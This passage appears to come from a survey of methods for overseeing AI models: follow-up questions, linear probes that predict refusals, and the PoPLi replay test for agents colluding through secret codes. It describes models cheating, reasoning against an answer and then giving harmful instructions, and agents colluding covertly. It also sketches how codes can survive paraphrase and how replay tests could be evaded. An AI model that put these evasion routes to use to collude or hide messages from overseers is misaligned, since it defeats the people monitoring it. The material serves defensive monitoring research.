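A more basic objection is that a monitor may not be able to rely on a model's reasoning even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports what it calls the first demonstrations of such failures. The paper expects the reasoning to reflect the key factors behind the answer, but not every detail of the computation. Reasoning fails this standard if it includes necessary steps but leaves out a key factor, much as a revolutionary's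 notebook might list the train times but not the plot.

### Asking follow-up questions

OpenAI researchers also tried to get more evidence from a model after it had answered. They left the original question, reasoning and answer in the conversation and added a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The model then reasoned again before replying, and the monitor read this new reasoning too.

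The follow-up questions generally made the models easier to monitor, especially when their initial reasoning was brief. Repeating the question and giving the monitor all the new reasoning helped further. Showing the monitor only the model's reply, without the reasoning behind it, helped less. The models' reasoning evidently revealed more than their replies to the user did.

This may be part of the reason models did not reliably admit to cheating when UK AISI asked them. The reasoning before their answers could have been more useful than the answers. But OpenAI's models had no particular reason to expect the question. A model that is routinely asked it, or that was penalised in training for admitting things in its reasoning, might learn to give a harmless account there as well.

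Follow-up questions work well alongside an ordinary monitor because a developer can ask them only in suspicious cases. With the date function, the monitor could first flag the lookup table and then have the model explain where the five answers came from. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary and tried only a few wordings.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input and predicts something about the model's behaviour. A linear probe multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. With 50 inputs h₁ to h₅₀, it calculates

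z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀h₅₀

and converts this into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The probe doesn't change the model it reads.

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used a probe to predict whether reasoning models would refuse harmful requests. They studied open models that their developers had further trained on mathematics and science, which had made the models less likely to refuse. For each sentence of the reasoning, they recorded the last layer's activations at the final token and reduced them to 50 numbers. The benchmarks' grading programs provided the labels by classifying each final response as safe or unsafe.

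The table shows F1 scores for one 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. Because most answers were unsafe, F1 here measures how well each method identified the rarer safe ones.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the reasoning text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| The benchmark's own harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
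| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Chan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to reasoning that contradicts the answer. In one example, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway. A text classifier predicts a refusal from the objection. Harmful reasoning also sometimes led to a safe answer.

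People were no better at this. Seven computer science students judged 60 examples and did worse than the probe, which was trained on only 100 examples. The full GPT-4.1, given the same 100 examples in its prompt, also did worse than the probe. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up misleading cues such as the length of the reasoning.

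The probe's lead was less consistent on other models. On a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, its F1 was 58.0, against 52.4 for the best harmfulness classifier. But its area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds, was lower, at 54.2 against 61.1. Some of its F1 advantage may therefore come from the particular threshold used.

A probe can also give an early warning. After about 20 sentences of reasoning, it could predict with moderate success whether an answer up to 50 sentences later would be safe. In one comparison, F1 rose from about 50 before the model had written any reasoning to between 75 and 80 once it had finished. The starting figure suggests that the probe was partly identifying requests the model tends to refuse, not just detecting a decision made during the reasoning. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the text monitors also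 received the request.

Predicting a refusal is much easier to set up than detecting covert intent. The researchers could label every example by grading the answer, and a developer could wait a few seconds and grade the answer too, instead of relying on the probe. A model that plans subtle sabotage may produce an answer that no grader recognises as harmful. Training a probe to detect such sabotage requires examples in which someone already knows the model's intent, which Smith and colleagues found hard to obtain. If researchers told a model to write fake repairs and trained a probe on them, the probe might learn to recognise only the instruction.

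Work with activations has since moved closer to that harder problem. For example, Anthropic used activations to find unwritten reasoning about graders in Mythos 5. Rose and colleagues, also in 2026, used probes to look for collusion between agents. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) points out that such a signal can be present when no agent acts on it, and proposes testing what the receiving agent does with a message.

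### Comparing a partner with an outsider

If two agents share a secret code, the receiver should react to the exact wording of a message, while an agent that doesn't know the code should react only to its ordinary meaning. Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi) measures this difference after the event, using saved prompts:

1. Choose a message from the logs, along with the full prompt in which the partner received it.
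2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Run the partner's prompt several times with the original message and several times with the new wording, and record what the partner does each time.
4. Repeat this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model in the partner's role. It receives the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.
5. Measure how much the rewording changed each agent's actions, and subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

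The measure of change is the total variation distance (TV) between the actions an agent takes after each version:

listening(agent) = average over messages of TV(actions after the original, actions after the rewording)

PoPLi = listening(partner) − listening(outsider)

For example, suppose the partner lowers its price in all five runs with the original message but in only one of five after the rewording. The total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of runs is 0.8. An agent's choices also vary by chance, so the method runs the original message five more times to measure this variation. If the partner lowers its price in four of those runs, the TV between the two sets with the original message is 0.2, and the corrected figure is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the outsider behaves the same way in all its runs, its figure is 0 and PoPLi is 0.6.

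Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. Each seller could send one message an hour to the other sellers. A script chose seller A's messages from short remarks about the market that began with either S or L. In the markets with a code, seller B had private instructions to keep its price unchanged after an S and lower it after an L. The experiment used five kinds of market, with ten markets and 40 tested messages for each kind. In the fifth kind, A also stated an intention in plain words, which sometimes agreed with the code and sometimes contradicted it.

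The table also shows how many of the ten markets a monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, flagged as containing collusion.

| Market | PoPLi | Flagged from A's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 | 9 |
| A and B share a bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, A openly states its intention | −0.10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 | 0 | 6 |
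| Secret code and a stated intention | 0.48 when they agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 0 | 9 |

PoPLi clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one. With the code alone, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.41 to 0.75. An earlier measurement of the same markets gave a gap of 0.62. All of that gap came from the partner, and rewording the messages had no measurable effect on the outsider. In the market with openly stated intentions, the outsider reacted slightly to what A's messages meant, so the near-zero gap there doesn't simply show that the outsider ignored them.

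Neither version of the monitor helped find the code. The one that read only A's messages cleared all 50 markets. This was unavoidable in the markets with only a code, because the script chose S and L the same way whether or not B knew what they meant. The other version flagged nearly every market, but flagged those with only a code least often.

The monitor's alarms still had some basis, because the other sellers, whose messages were unscripted, talked openly about price floors even in the markets that Denamganaï labelled as free of collusion. A competition lawyer might well consider those alarms justified. But the monitor never named A and B as the colluding pair, whereas PoPLi tests a particular sender and receiver.

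The experiment was much simpler than a real investigation. It used one environment and one agent model, and the researcher supplied both the code and A's messages. It therefore shows that PoPLi can detect an agent following a code, but it doesn't show that agents would invent one. The first-letter code is also easy to detect, since rewording nearly always changes the first letter. A and B did not try to defeat the test. Agents that expected replays could include a secret sign in genuine messages and ignore any message without it, although a partner that stopped responding to reworded messages might look suspicious.

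### What rewording leaves in place

PoPLi can't detect a code that survives rewording. Suppose A mentions the weather to mean "keep your price" and transport costs to mean "lower it". Any faithful paraphrase still mentions the weather or transport, so B reacts the same way to both versions and the gap is zero. PoPLi also misses collusion through a shared bonus, which needs no message.

Only some dog whistles depend on exact wording. Changing "big pharma" to "large drug companies" keeps much the same ordinary meaning but removes the stock phrase. A reader who knows anti-vaccine writing should react to the change more than one who doesn't, which is the pattern PoPLi measures. But a plain paraphrase of the post about bicycles that "walk off by themselves" would still blame the newcomers, because the accusation comes from mentioning missing bicycles right after their arrival.

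Denamganaï's test could miss even a dog whistle that depends on exact wording if the model learned it in training. The outsider in the test is another copy of the partner's model, so it would have learned the second meaning too. Denamganaï suggests comparing several outsiders, including a model from another company. That would help with a convention peculiar to one model, but probably not with a widely discussed phrase such as "big pharma", whose second meaning any large model is likely to have learned.

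An overseer can also reword every message before it arrives. Denamganaï reviews earlier work on this defence. Roger and Greenblatt found in 2023 that paraphrasing limited the codes they had built to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. In a 2025 study by Mathew and colleagues, one-bit codes designed to survive paraphrasing still got through more than 90% of the time. One bit is enough to signal to a seller whether to keep or lower its price, or to the loan model whether an applicant is English or Welsh.

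A developer could also test a single model's reasoning by paraphrasing it, letting the model continue and checking whether its decision changes. A change would show that the exact words mattered, but models can also be sensitive to wording for innocent reasons. The test therefore needs a comparison model, such as a copy saved before the training that may have taught the model a code. For the loan model, the developer could check whether rewording the summaries affected the trained decision-maker more than the earlier copy. This would miss the slant if the paraphrase kept the summaries' doubtful tone, which it might do because tone is part of the meaning. Denamganaï tested only separate agents, so using paraphrase on a single model's reasoning remains speculative.

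### What each method requires

| Method | What the overseer needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Logs of the task, files, actions and surrounding messages | Texts whose meaning depends on the situation | Harmful plans that fit an innocent situation |
| Record of earlier runs | Logs of many runs with known outcomes | Habits, and situations in which misbehaviour is common | New or very rare misbehaviour |
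| Follow-up questions | The saved conversation, the same model and its new reasoning | Motives that brief reasoning left out | A model that keeps to a false account |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Signals that the text lacks or contradicts | Behaviour unlike the training examples |
| PoPLi | Saved prompts and the ability to replay them | A private code in the wording of messages between agents | Codes in the meaning, shared knowledge, and collusion without messages |

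An outside auditor may be able to use only some of this evidence. A company can share its logs without sharing its model, but a probe needs the model's activations. PoPLi doesn't need activations, but the auditor needs to run the same model the partner used. If the company has since replaced that model, a replay may no longer show how the partner would have acted. In Denamganaï's test, the most common response when replaying an unchanged prompt matched the recorded action 84% to 92% of the time.

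The amount of computation each method needs also affects which cases it can cover. A linear probe adds little, so a developer could run it on every trace. Follow-up questions and replays require new runs of the model, and PoPLi used at least 30 runs per message in this experiment, so these methods make more sense for cases that another monitor has flagged. But that monitor may miss a well-hidden code. To find such codes, a developer would also have to replay some messages that looked ordinary, choosing them at random or focusing on agents that could do the most damage.
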